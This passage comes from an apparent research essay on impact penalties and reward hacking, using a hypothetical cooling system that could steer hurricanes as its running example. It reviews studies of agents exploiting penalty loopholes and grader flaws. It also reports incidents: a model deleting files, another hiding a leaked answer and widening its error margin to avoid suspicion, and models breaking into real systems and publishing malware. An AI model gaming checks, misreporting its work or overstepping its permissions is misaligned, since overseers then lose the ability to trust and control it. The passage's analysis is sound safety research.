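That bound assumes that the agent learns nothing about other outcomes when it learns how good one is. Stuart Armstrong rejects this assumption in a reply to the patching argument. Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids breaking white vases, then the robot breaks a blue one, and the owner keeps adding prohibitions until they cover black vases with cloisonné enamel. Armstrong suggests that the robot should instead work out what the patches have in common and conclude that it shouldn't break vases. Even the first patch requires some learning of this kind, because the robot has to recognize white vases in any room and any light.

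Armstrong hoped that enough varied patches might let an agent infer quite different prohibitions, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. The post leaves open whether an agent could learn this rather than simply learning to manipulate people.

A commenter on the post added that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and that "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people reward an agent by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits all the evidence may be to get the button pressed.

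Hurricanes are a difficult case for Armstrong's approach for the same reason. Suppose the designers forbid the system from sending a hurricane to Houston, then to Tampa, then to New Orleans. A very simple rule, "Don't change where hurricanes go", covers all three prohibitions, but ordinary cooling breaks it too. The designers want the system not to choose a schedule in order to influence where storms land. They can't teach it this with examples labelled only by where storms landed, and would need examples labelled by how the system chose.

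Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that generalizes perfectly within each group of equally good outcomes but not at all between groups. The bound then depends on how easily the agent can reach some outcome in a group. They argue that the bound stays large, but their argument assumes that either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. This assumption seems too strong, because "the ports are still standing" covers countless outcomes, and an agent can nearly always reach one of them. But outcomes in which the agent has wrecked something else instead aren't as good as the rest, and splitting the group to account for that makes each part harder to reach. How far the theorem supports the patching argument therefore depends on how broadly an agent can generalize about what people value, which the theorem doesn't establish.

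### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Designers can also penalize departures from trusted behaviour instead of changes to the world. Developers of language models commonly do this when they train a model on a reward learned from human judgments. They maximize

E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the measured reward, π is the new model's behaviour, π₀ is the original model's, and β sets the price of each unit of divergence. This is U − λD again with a different D, and it has leaks of its own.

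Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split R into true utility plus an error. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They show that the result depends on how often the error is very large. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value rises. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some new behaviour can earn arbitrarily high expected reward with arbitrarily little divergence from that model. If the heavy tail comes entirely from the error, the new behaviour can earn that reward with no gain in true utility.

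An agent can raise its expected reward with little divergence by making a huge reward error slightly more likely. Suppose the chance that the reward exceeds t is 1/t³, and an agent raises it to 10/t. This adds about 10 points or more to the expected reward. The divergence is about 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at t = 1,000, and only about 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. If the chance of exceeding t were e^−t instead, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats whatever t the agent chose. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise finds that as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the true goal, strong optimization goes from useless to harmful.

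Amplification is one way to get a heavy tail. Suppose a small push to something that raises the agent's reward grows exponentially at rate κ and has a constant chance μ per unit of time of ceasing to grow. The probability that it ends up more than x times its original size is then x^(−μ/κ), which is heavy-tailed. Real growth eventually saturates, and a data centre can't save more than its whole cooling bill, so the theorem doesn't fit the hurricane example well. It is a better fit for an agent that trades shares, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed.

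Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty can bring unlimited true utility when errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. They tested two reward models for language, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring text also found nothing useful to an agent, since producing the best example 1 percent of the time would take over 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. But they doubt that real errors are independent of utility. Earlier experiments found that optimizing a reward too hard made true performance worse, which should not happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent.

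*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a penalty can fail even without a heavy-tailed distribution. The penalty usually compares the agent with a model that has learned to predict the trusted behaviour, because designers don't have the behaviour itself. In a new situation, a careful model has too little evidence to rule out actions that the trusted people would never take, so the agent can take those actions and incur only a small penalty.

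The proof uses an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis about the trusted people, another says that they behave the same way until some unprecedented event E and then pursue the agent's objective almost perfectly. Before E happens, no evidence can tell the two apart. The second program is longer by only about

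d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)

bits, where K is the length of the shortest program for something, d is a small constant, v is the score the agent wants, and ξ is the probability that the predictor gave to events so far. If that comes to 20 bits, the predictor must give the switch at least about a one-in-a-million share of its belief in the original. The agent pays roughly 20 bits of divergence, once, and can then pursue its objective for as long as it likes.

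More data helps little. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues also trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, rewarding it for cheerful replies from a student played by an unmodified copy of Mixtral. The teacher's total divergence per conversation was limited to 10 or 20 nats. It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half marks. Falling silent used up some of the allowed divergence, but staying silent added little more. A limit of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even that share of real conversations. The experiment supports the idea that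 an agent can exploit a predictor's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. It doesn't test whether catastrophic plans are simple, and Mixtral is far from an ideal Bayesian.

One proposed remedy is a pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability of asking a human for help. With high probability, an agent that stays close to this predictor stays at least as close to how the trusted people would act. Nobody knows how to compute the predictor efficiently.

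In a chaotic system, a KL penalty would not be enough even if it were measured against a perfect copy of the trusted people. Cohen and colleagues favour this penalty because any outcome that is impossible under the trusted behaviour stays impossible. But a trusted operator who varies the fans for ordinary reasons moves hurricanes around at random, so terrible outcomes are possible and not even very rare. In the twenty-region example, at least nine of the ten industrial regions are hit by chance in 11 out of 1,024 seasons. A system with perfect forecasts could run only the fan schedules that lead to those seasons, all of which the operator might have run. The divergence would be ln(1,024/11), or about 4.5 nats, which is less than half of the smaller budget in the Mixtral experiment.

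### Search, payoff and maximization

The patching argument fails if the system's search never reaches the unmeasured channel. A controller whose search covers only the next hour's fan speeds and server-room temperature will not find a plan that involves a hurricane. Steering a hurricane would also take far more observation and force than any data centre has, and trained networks may not plan in this way at all.

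The channel must also offer a high enough score. If steering scored 9 instead of 13, ordinary cooling would beat it at every λ. A system whose score covers only the coming year has little reason to attack industry, because lower emissions would take much longer than a year to make the building easier to cool. Any single exotic channel probably offers no better plan, but the argument doesn't depend on the weather in particular, and a capable planner may have many channels to choose from. If each of 100 unmeasured channels had an independent 2 percent chance of containing a better plan, the chance that at least one did would be 87 percent.

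Finally, the argument assumes an agent that takes the best plan it can find. In the comments on Arbital's entry, Paul Christiano agreed that maximizing a goal minus an ad hoc penalty looks doomed, so he expected sensible people not to build an agent that does this. He reasoned that if designers cannot define what they want, they should build something that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. His alternative was an agent that takes the actions its overseers would approve of. Eliezer Yudkowsky suspected that such an agent would turn out to maximize over a rich space of options once someone worked out the details.

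A theorem by Marklund and colleagues supports Christiano's position. They prove that even a few bits of information about people's preferences can make an agent more useful than one that acts in ignorance, if designers limit its optimization by the right amount. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, establishes that a suitable objective and limit exist, but not how to find them.

Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction q of some trusted set of actions instead of taking the best. A quantilizer can make any outcome at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted set. With q at 1 percent, a disaster that had a one-in-a-million chance would have at most a one-in-10,000 chance. This protects well against plans that trusted people would almost never think of. A satisficing agent, which accepts any plan above some score, is less well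 protected. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error in the score is heavy-tailed, raising the required score eventually selects only for error and does not improve true utility.

Chaos weakens the quantilizer's protection too, because trusted fan schedules routinely cause hurricanes. If the score depends on how many industrial regions are hit and the system has perfect forecasts, the top 1 percent of ordinary schedules are almost exactly those that hit nine or ten regions. Choosing among them at random does not protect the factories. Arbital recommends confining an agent to strategies that people have approved instead of forbidding an ever-growing set of bad ones, but a list of approved fan schedules would contain the same dangerous ones. The danger comes from the system's ability to identify those schedules, which it would lack without a weather model.

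## When training rewards an exploit the agent does not foresee

Training in a simulator could in principle find fan schedules that send hurricanes towards factories, even if the controller has no weather model. But this works only if a schedule that led to reward once tends to do so again.

In a simple policy-gradient method, a common kind of reinforcement learning, the agent takes an action a in situation s and receives a reward R. The training program then changes the agent's parameters θ by

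Δθ = η · (R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of that action in that situation, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes it likelier, η is a small step size, and b is the average reward. An action that earned more than average becomes likelier in similar situations, and one that earned less becomes rarer. The formula has no term for why the action paid. If a vent setting earned extra reward because it started a storm, the update strengthens it just as it would strengthen a setting that moved more hot air. The result is a reinforced exploit.

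### Bugs that pay every time

Good historical examples come from artificial evolution, in which a computer repeatedly copies the best-scoring programs with random changes. It works differently from reinforcement learning, but it also strengthens whatever scored well and has no foresight. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects researchers' stories about it.

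Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures in the 1990s, wanted some to swim. The physics simulator calculated motion in small steps, and its errors accumulated when something moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. In a later project by other researchers, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures evolved to have only a few cells, and during the long steps their undersides sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out hard enough to make them vibrate across the floor.

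In 1997, students at the University of Texas held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player opened with an extremely distant move. Opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, so the evolved player won by forfeit. That player's only input was the board, so it almost certainly had no representation of its opponents' memory.

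In all of these cases, a small movement or a single number had a disproportionate effect every time. A blind search needs to find such repeatable amplification only once, because descendants that inherit the trick will benefit from it too.

In another of the stories, researchers wanted neural networks to learn during their lifetimes which foods were poisonous, but by accident, food and poison always alternated. The networks that evolved had almost no connections. They ignored what was in front of them and alternated between eating and not eating, which was always correct. Once the researchers removed the repetition by randomizing the order, the trick no longer worked.

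Errors in a penalty can also be systematic or random. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that penalties with random errors held up better in training than similarly accurate ones with systematic errors. An impact penalty that always overlooks relocated storms has a systematic error.

### A nudge that pays half the time

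In a chaotic channel, the right push depends on the starting state. Suppose that in half of all starting states, pushing warm air east eventually brings a hurricane to an industrial port and earns +1. In the other half, the same push steers a hurricane away from the port and earns −1. Pushing west does the reverse. An agent that tells the two kinds of state apart with accuracy p earns on average

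p · (+1) + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

which is 0 at p = 0.5 and 0.8 at p = 0.9.

At p = 0.5, training strengthens a push after lucky episodes and weakens it after unlucky ones, and on average these changes cancel. If the agent can tell the states apart, the changes become linked to different observations and no longer cancel. If each push also costs 0.1 in electricity, pushing is better than leaving the vents alone only when p exceeds 0.55. Below that, training tends to eliminate the pushing.

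Weak forecasting skill also takes a long time to show in the rewards. The last column below gives the approximate number of episodes before the average reward is two standard errors above zero, a rough sign that the reward isn't due to luck.

| Accuracy p | Average reward | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 10,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 12 |
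| 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 or 3 |

The agent gains reward on average only if it both forecasts better than chance and acts on its forecasts. If its forecasts are correct with probability p, and it follows them in a share w of episodes and pushes at random in the rest, its average reward is w(2p − 1). Following the forecasts more often doesn't raise this average when p is 0.5, nor does improving them when w is 0. Once both are slightly above those values, increasing either makes increasing the other more rewarding. The initial forecasting skill will probably have to come from something other than this reward, such as a forecasting module that the system uses to prepare for hot days.

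An agent could also learn from rewards alone which push to use in each state, but chaos makes this slow. In a toy example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops any whole part. In binary, this deletes the first digit after the point, so whether the number is at least one half after ten steps depends only on the eleventh digit of the starting value. If that digit determines which push is rewarded, the starting states that need one push alternate with those that need the other in 2,048 narrow stripes. An agent whose sensor reads only ten digits stays at chance (p = 0.5) however long it trains. One that reads eleven could learn the right push for each stripe separately, but every further step doubles the number of stripes. An agent that knows the doubling rule can instead calculate the right push for all of them.

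A simulator that always started from the same few weather states would remove this obstacle. Each state would come up repeatedly, so training could find a push that worked for it, just as it could find a bug to exploit. The agent would seem to steer storms well, but in new weather its accuracy would drop back to 0.5. Varying the starting states prevents this memorization, so an agent that still steers storms after training probably has real skill.

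The 2p − 1 calculation assumes a single push followed by a long wait. Steering by repeated correction is much easier to learn, because a rule such as "if the storm has drifted north, push south" works from nearly any starting state. Training could strengthen that rule by trial and error, much as it can teach a controller to balance a pole.

### Noise in the gradients

Some training methods calculate how the reward depends on the agent's parameters by taking derivatives through the simulator itself. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, explain why this often fails in chaotic systems. If sₜ is the state at step t, the influence of an early change in the parameters on a much later state contains the product

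(∂sₜ/∂sₜ₋₁) · … · (∂s₂/∂s₁) · (∂s₁/∂θ)

where each factor except the last gives the effect of one state on the next. If those factors are typically about 1.1, the product after 400 steps is roughly 4 × 10¹⁶. From a slightly different start, it may be just as large with the opposite sign. The average reward over many runs can change smoothly with θ even though the derivatives from single runs are enormous and contradict one another.

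Metz and colleagues tried to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk using derivatives taken through the steps of the simulation. Taking derivatives through all 400 steps of an episode never produced a useful gait, despite an extensive search over training settings. Using fewer steps worked only within a narrow range of lengths. With very few steps, the robot usually learned to lunge forward a short distance and stay there.

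Averaging over more runs reduces the noise only by the square root of their number. If sensitivity doubles every two days, extending the horizon by two days requires four times as many runs, and extending it by 20 days requires about a million times as many. *PIPPS* (2019) calls this the "curse of chaos". A single sample then gives essentially no information about how to improve the average, and limiting the size of each update doesn't help when its direction is random.

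However, this obstacle applies only to derivatives taken through the simulator. Metz and colleagues recommend "black-box" methods, which use only the rewards, as the policy-gradient formula above does. In theory such methods need more trials as the number of parameters grows, but their noise doesn't explode with the horizon. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a review of simulators that supply derivatives, advises comparing the noise of the two approaches at the horizon in use. Exploding derivatives therefore offer no protection when developers train language models with policy gradients, although a blind push still earns nothing on average under either approach.

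Hakim and Agrawal's search used derivatives through a weather model to turn a simulated Hurricane Fiona towards the United States. It succeeded partly because it covered only 48 hours from one known starting state, so it did not have to average over conflicting runs.

### Which loopholes training finds

Even a repeatable exploit has to occur during training before rewards can strengthen it. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) rewarded a language model for correct answers to maths problems while leaking each answer in the prompt. In one version the model could copy the answer, and in others it needed one, two or three steps of arithmetic to recover it, for example working out 12 from 3 × 3 + 3. The model reached nearly full reward within a few training steps when it could copy the answer, and took longer with each added step of arithmetic. Every version ended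 near full reward, so making the loophole harder to use only delayed the hacking.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which loophole a model would exploit first. They trained a small language model on maths problems, with another language model as the judge. Some judges mark worthless answers, such as a lone curly bracket, as correct. For each type of worthless answer, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the model produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it. They called the result its exposure. The model learned to exploit a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the type it exploited first had the highest exposure. That type had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of the 12.

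The researchers first had to fine-tune the model to give the worthless answers, since it had produced them only 19 times in 174,760 responses. Without this fine-tuning, the model did not learn the exploit within 300 training steps. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) similarly fine-tunes models to produce a chosen phrase at different rates, to measure how the starting rate affects whether reinforcement succeeds.

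A one-push steering schedule would have very low exposure in a blind agent, because random nudges almost never come close to the best one. Lyu and colleagues also point out that a type of answer becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer in its group. If training rewards a blind push half the time, and the alternatives equally often, the push does not become more common, however often the agent tries it.

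All the exploitation in these experiments happened on hard problems. The training method samples eight answers to the same problem, then adjusts each answer's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the spread. A rewarded answer's adjusted score is about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight to earn a reward, but only about 0.35 if seven do. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly where honest attempts mostly fail. A heavy impact penalty might create similar conditions, because if λ is high enough to make ordinary cooling score badly, any schedule that escapes the penalty would score far better than the rest.

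How often a model hacks at the start of training doesn't determine when hacking will take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and noted when at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. A model that hacked more often at the start could take much longer to reach that point than one that hacked less. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all affected the timing, which also varied between runs with identical settings. Reordering the same problems let models train for nearly twice as long before hacking took over. These results are compatible with the findings of Lyu and colleagues, who mainly compared loopholes within a single run, where the training settings are the same for every loophole.

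### Habits and reward-seeking

Researchers disagree about whether training gives an agent habits that once earned reward or a drive to get reward. An agent with habits would repeat the exploits that training happened to reinforce, while a reward-seeking agent would look for new ones.

Alex Turner, who devised attainable utility preservation, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens an agent's habits. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI is probably processing information about rubbish and bins when it is rewarded, so training strengthens that processing. If the AI later works out that the button causes reinforcement, it has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened thoughts about the button.

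Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in the environment, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness without making organisms pursue fitness as such. Some theorems guarantee that an agent will eventually maximize reward, but Turner argues that their conditions fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

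Turner's essay covers only model-free policy-gradient training. The writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and held that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to an online question post, *when is reward ever the optimization target*. Turner also left open what happens when training starts from a language model. That now looks like the most important gap in the argument, because a language model was trained on text about rewards, graders and cheating before it receives its first reward. It may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

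Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned one version of each copy on invented documents in which the automated grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned another version on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each version then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although breaking the promise would let it finish a programming task. A copy from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A copy from early in training did so 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively.

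The method resembles the tests of aim for the data centre. The researchers found a similar trend for trivial preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader on average across 14 programming evaluations, although the trend was weak or mixed in some of them.

These results are strong evidence that training can make a model more responsive to what it thinks the grader wants. They do not refute Turner, whose "reward optimizer" would reliably choose reward over completing the task if it could have only one. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader affect what it does, whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

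Turner has since defended the original position in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. A commenter there took a middle view, that o3 seems to want to "solve the task" in certain programming contexts and probably wouldn't short-circuit its own reward if it could. But "the task" is closer to reward than to what people intend, since tampering with the tests can count as solving it. The commenter expected that if this tendency grew, it would make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons as pure reward-seeking.

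In the hurricane case, the commenter's point seems more important than the definition of a reward optimizer. A planner that wants a high score on "cool the building with little measured impact" has a reason to look for unmeasured channels, even if it would never tamper with its own reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* usefully distinguishes AIs that seek reward or influence from those that merely repeat learned tricks, such as hardcoding the answers to faulty tests. An AI that only repeats learned tricks is limited to those that were rewarded during training, which for a blind agent excludes steering a storm with a single push.

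### From a learned hack to a deliberate one

According to Højmark and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on overt reward hacks increased its misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. The suggested explanation is that the model learns to treat winning the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task. Deng and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2026) for the similar concern that hacking learned in training may lead to harmful actions after deployment.

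Højmark and colleagues also applied their test to two models that outside researchers had trained to hack. They measured how far each model's programming style shifted towards the style it believed the grader preferred. The average shift was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 86 points for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the shift was 2 points before this training and 15 after. The hacking was unrelated to programming style, so both models had learned something more general than a particular trick.

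In this way, training could lead indirectly to deliberate exploitation of chaos. Suppose an agent learns to exploit a simulator bug or a flawed test because doing so is rewarded every time, and in the process becomes more inclined to look for whatever scores well. If someone later gives it a good weather model, observations and enough control over the air, it could work out that the penalty doesn't cover relocated storms. The 2p − 1 barrier would not have prevented this, because the agent need not have been rewarded for steering storms during training. The experiments support the early steps of this process in language models, mostly on programming tasks, but they don't test whether such a model would go on to exploit a chaotic physical system. If it would, removing weather from the training environment would not be enough to rule out storm steering later.

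## What tested and deployed agents appear to know about their side effects

As of December 2026, no developer of a leading AI model appears to have announced that it trains or runs the model under a formal impact penalty, and nobody appears to have reported an AI agent steering a chaotic system outside a simulation. Anthropic does train its Claude models on some deliberately impossible tasks, where they earn reward only by accepting failure. This rewards one kind of good conduct but doesn't measure change against a baseline, as an impact penalty would.

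The evidence on real agents therefore concerns harm through ordinary channels, such as deleted files, broken software and break-ins, where the damage usually follows soon after the action. It can show whether an agent had information about a harm and how much weight it gave that information, but not whether the same agent would exploit an unmeasured chaotic channel.

### Agents that lose points for harm

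Researchers first tried side-effect penalties in toy worlds. In SafeLife (2020), a set of Game of Life puzzles, an agent earns points for making or removing patterns of cells. SafeLife measures how much the agent disturbs the rest of the board compared with a run in which it does nothing. Turner used these puzzles to test attainable utility preservation. The agents were model-free, so they made no forecasts to compare with the damage. Language models are easier to investigate because they write out some of their reasoning and can answer questions about it.

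*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested a harm penalty on pairs of language-model agents working in a shared code repository. Each agent had its own task and owned certain files. One always needed a change to a file the other owned, and the rules required such changes to go through a reviewer. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stopped responding. The owner could still make the change itself, but it earned no points for helping.

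On "trap" tasks, the obvious change broke software belonging to a third team that was not in the conversation. In one case, an agent needed to fetch 1,000 records at a time, but the shared limit was 100. Raising the shared limit caused harm, while adding a separate limit for the agent's own service did not. Every trap had a careful solution like this that worked just as well for the requester.

Under the penalty, both agents lost 10 points for each of the third team's tests that failed, the same amount they earned for each test passed on their own tasks. They also saw a running record of their losses. In two other versions of the experiment, the agents lost no points but received reports of what had broken. All the agents in this comparison ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The last column is derived from the two before it.

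| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Harmful tasks out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 |
| Harm penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 |
| Report of failures and edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 |
| Report that also traces the exact cause | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful tasks. If the agents had just done fewer favours, with the same share harmful, about 62 harmful tasks would have remained, so most of the improvement probably came from doing favours more carefully. The penalty also discouraged some harmless help. On one task, an owner without the penalty made a safe change for its colleague. With the penalty, the owner approved the same proposal but didn't change the file, and the requester kept appealing to the absent reviewer.

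The agents almost certainly did not seek the harm. A helper earned nothing for a favour, and a harmful favour gained the requester no more than a careful one would have. Much of the harm seems to have been unforeseen, because reports of the damage, with no points deducted, reduced it nearly as much as the penalty did. The tests that agents could run still passed after a harmful change, so an agent that relied on them saw nothing wrong. Earlier warnings also reduced the harm. In the main experiment, 49.7 percent of GPT-6 Luna's favours on trap tasks did harm when the warm-up tasks had been harmless, compared with 25.0 percent when the agents had watched the reviewer reject harmful changes.

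A more careful agent could have foreseen most of this harm. After the same harmless warm-ups and with no penalty, 75.2 percent of the favours that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did in trap tasks caused harm, as did 70.3 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same files to read, and none of its favours in these tasks caused harm. Most of the harm therefore looks like negligence by the standards of the Model Penal Code.

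The 34 harmful tasks that remained under the penalty are harder to classify. Once an agent had lost points, it knew that favours could break other teams' software, so carrying on without checking would be closer to recklessness. But each task was different, and the running record showed how many tests had failed but not why. The penalty gave agents information as well as a reason to use it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the lost points.

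A penalty of this kind applies only after the damage. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, instead have a language model consider side effects before it acts. They describe the goal as choosing, at each step, the action a that maximizes

r(a, s) − e(a, s)

where s is the current state, r is the action's contribution to the task and e its potential side effects. This is U − λD with λ set to 1, although in practice the method never calculates e as a single quantity. The model first writes three to five safety constraints for the task. It then generates several candidate actions, combines the best and rewrites the worst, and a second model picks the one that best balances safety and usefulness. If every candidate breaks the constraints, the system stops.

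In simulated tasks with software tools, this cut GPT-4's rate of unsafe behaviour from 22.2 to 7.0 percent, while its helpfulness score fell from 7.57 to 7.28. A simpler safety check reduced unsafe behaviour just as much but lowered helpfulness to 4.17. For Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, the rate fell from 33.1 to 6.3 percent.

Asking for the list of constraints was enough to lower GPT-3.5's rate from 31.7 to 7.1 percent, so the model could already name many of the risks it would otherwise have run. These models are several generations old, and the paper gives two different figures for GPT-3.5 under the full method, 6.99 and 2.08 percent, so the exact sizes of the effects are doubtful. Like any penalty based on beliefs, the method also misses side effects that neither model identifies.

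### Signs of awareness inside a model

An agent's words are an unreliable guide to what it knows, so some researchers look at its internal activity instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports such an investigation of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners in April 2026. During internal use, early versions of the model had sometimes deleted files without being asked, overwritten another programmer's work, or changed a live database when the user had only asked a question about it.

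The main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks a model's internal activity into many recurring patterns, called features. Researchers name a feature after the kind of text that activates it most strongly, such as "unsafe and risky code". Anthropic also used an "activation verbalizer", a version of the model trained to describe internal activity in ordinary language. Its descriptions can include made-up details, so Anthropic relied mainly on themes that came up repeatedly. The researchers also used steering, which means strengthening or weakening particular patterns to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

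Features that mark an action as unsafe or against the rules were often active while the model did something destructive or overstepped its permissions. Anthropic took real transcripts, cut them off just before the destructive act, and had the model continue from there many times to find out what made it go ahead or hold back. The model was less likely to act destructively when it reasoned first. Strengthening patterns associated with caution or perfectionism made it reason more and act destructively less often. Strengthening patterns associated with peacefulness and relaxation had the opposite effect, which Anthropic had not expected.

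The "unsafe and risky code" feature had more complicated effects. In one transcript, the model was searching for login credentials that the user had not given it. Weakening the feature made the model continue the task by ordinary means, apparently without considering the search. Strengthening it often made the model identify the search as unsafe and refuse. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made misconduct more common, and only greater strengthening suppressed it. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and a sense that the action is bad, and that this sense prevents the action only when the feature is strong enough.

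These findings fit reckless disregard better than deliberate or incidental exploitation. Losing a colleague's work did nothing for the user's task, so the model had no apparent reason to cause it. But the model had some internal signal of risk, so it doesn't seem to have been ignorant of the danger. The signal carried too little weight, and interventions that gave the risk more weight often prevented the act. Likewise, a reckless data-centre system would respond to a broader penalty only if the evidence of risk entered its planning. Anthropic's steering experiments come close to testing that condition directly.

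In one episode, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model accidentally wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features associated with cheating became strongly active once it had seen the answer. It then submitted the leaked figure without disclosing the leak, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. An agent can therefore find an advantage by accident and start exploiting it deliberately a few steps later.

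Anthropic traced some of the behaviour to training by searching the training data for distinctive phrases and commands from the bad episodes. The search sometimes found examples that had reinforced closely related behaviour. In those cases, the behaviour was at least partly a reinforced exploit, like the loopholes that models learn in laboratory studies. After this stage of training, the model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than before, but was modestly less deceptive and destructive.

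An active feature does not prove that a model knew it was doing wrong. In one training episode, the model had no tool for deleting files because of a fault, so it emptied them instead, which was a valid solution. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered emptying them. In another episode, features for breaking policy and keeping secrets were active as the model planned a way round a block, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that it considered the plan legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the evasion but did not show that the model thought it was wrong.

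"Often" is also a loose measure, because Anthropic chose these transcripts for their misconduct and didn't report how frequently the same features are active during similar harmless work. Even a reliable "unsafe" signal would be much less specific than a forecast of who would be harmed and how. The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which changing a pattern changed what the model did, but most of those experiments concerned a few kinds of coding mishap in early versions of one model.

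In a simulated workplace test, the final version of Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3 percent of runs and gave up too easily or was otherwise ineffective in another 0.5 percent. In a June 2026 document, Anthropic rated the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5, slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment and reported that it still sometimes acted recklessly or destructively. According to a passage a Hacker News user quoted from that document, Anthropic's analysis indicated that Mythos 5 was aware that such actions were transgressive. A few weeks later, Anthropic disclosed much more serious cases.

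### Attacks on real systems during exercises

In September 2026, Anthropic published a detailed review of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' computer systems. In each case, the model was doing a hacking exercise whose goal was to find a secret piece of information on a target machine. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

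Anthropic found two recurring problems. One was recklessness, meaning that the models kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on.

The worst case involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious program in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed the program, and the model then entered a security company's live database. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines belonged to security firms that routinely test new software. The repository removed the program within an hour.

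Throughout the incidents, the model's written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic considered that a mistake because it had relied only on the model's stated beliefs.

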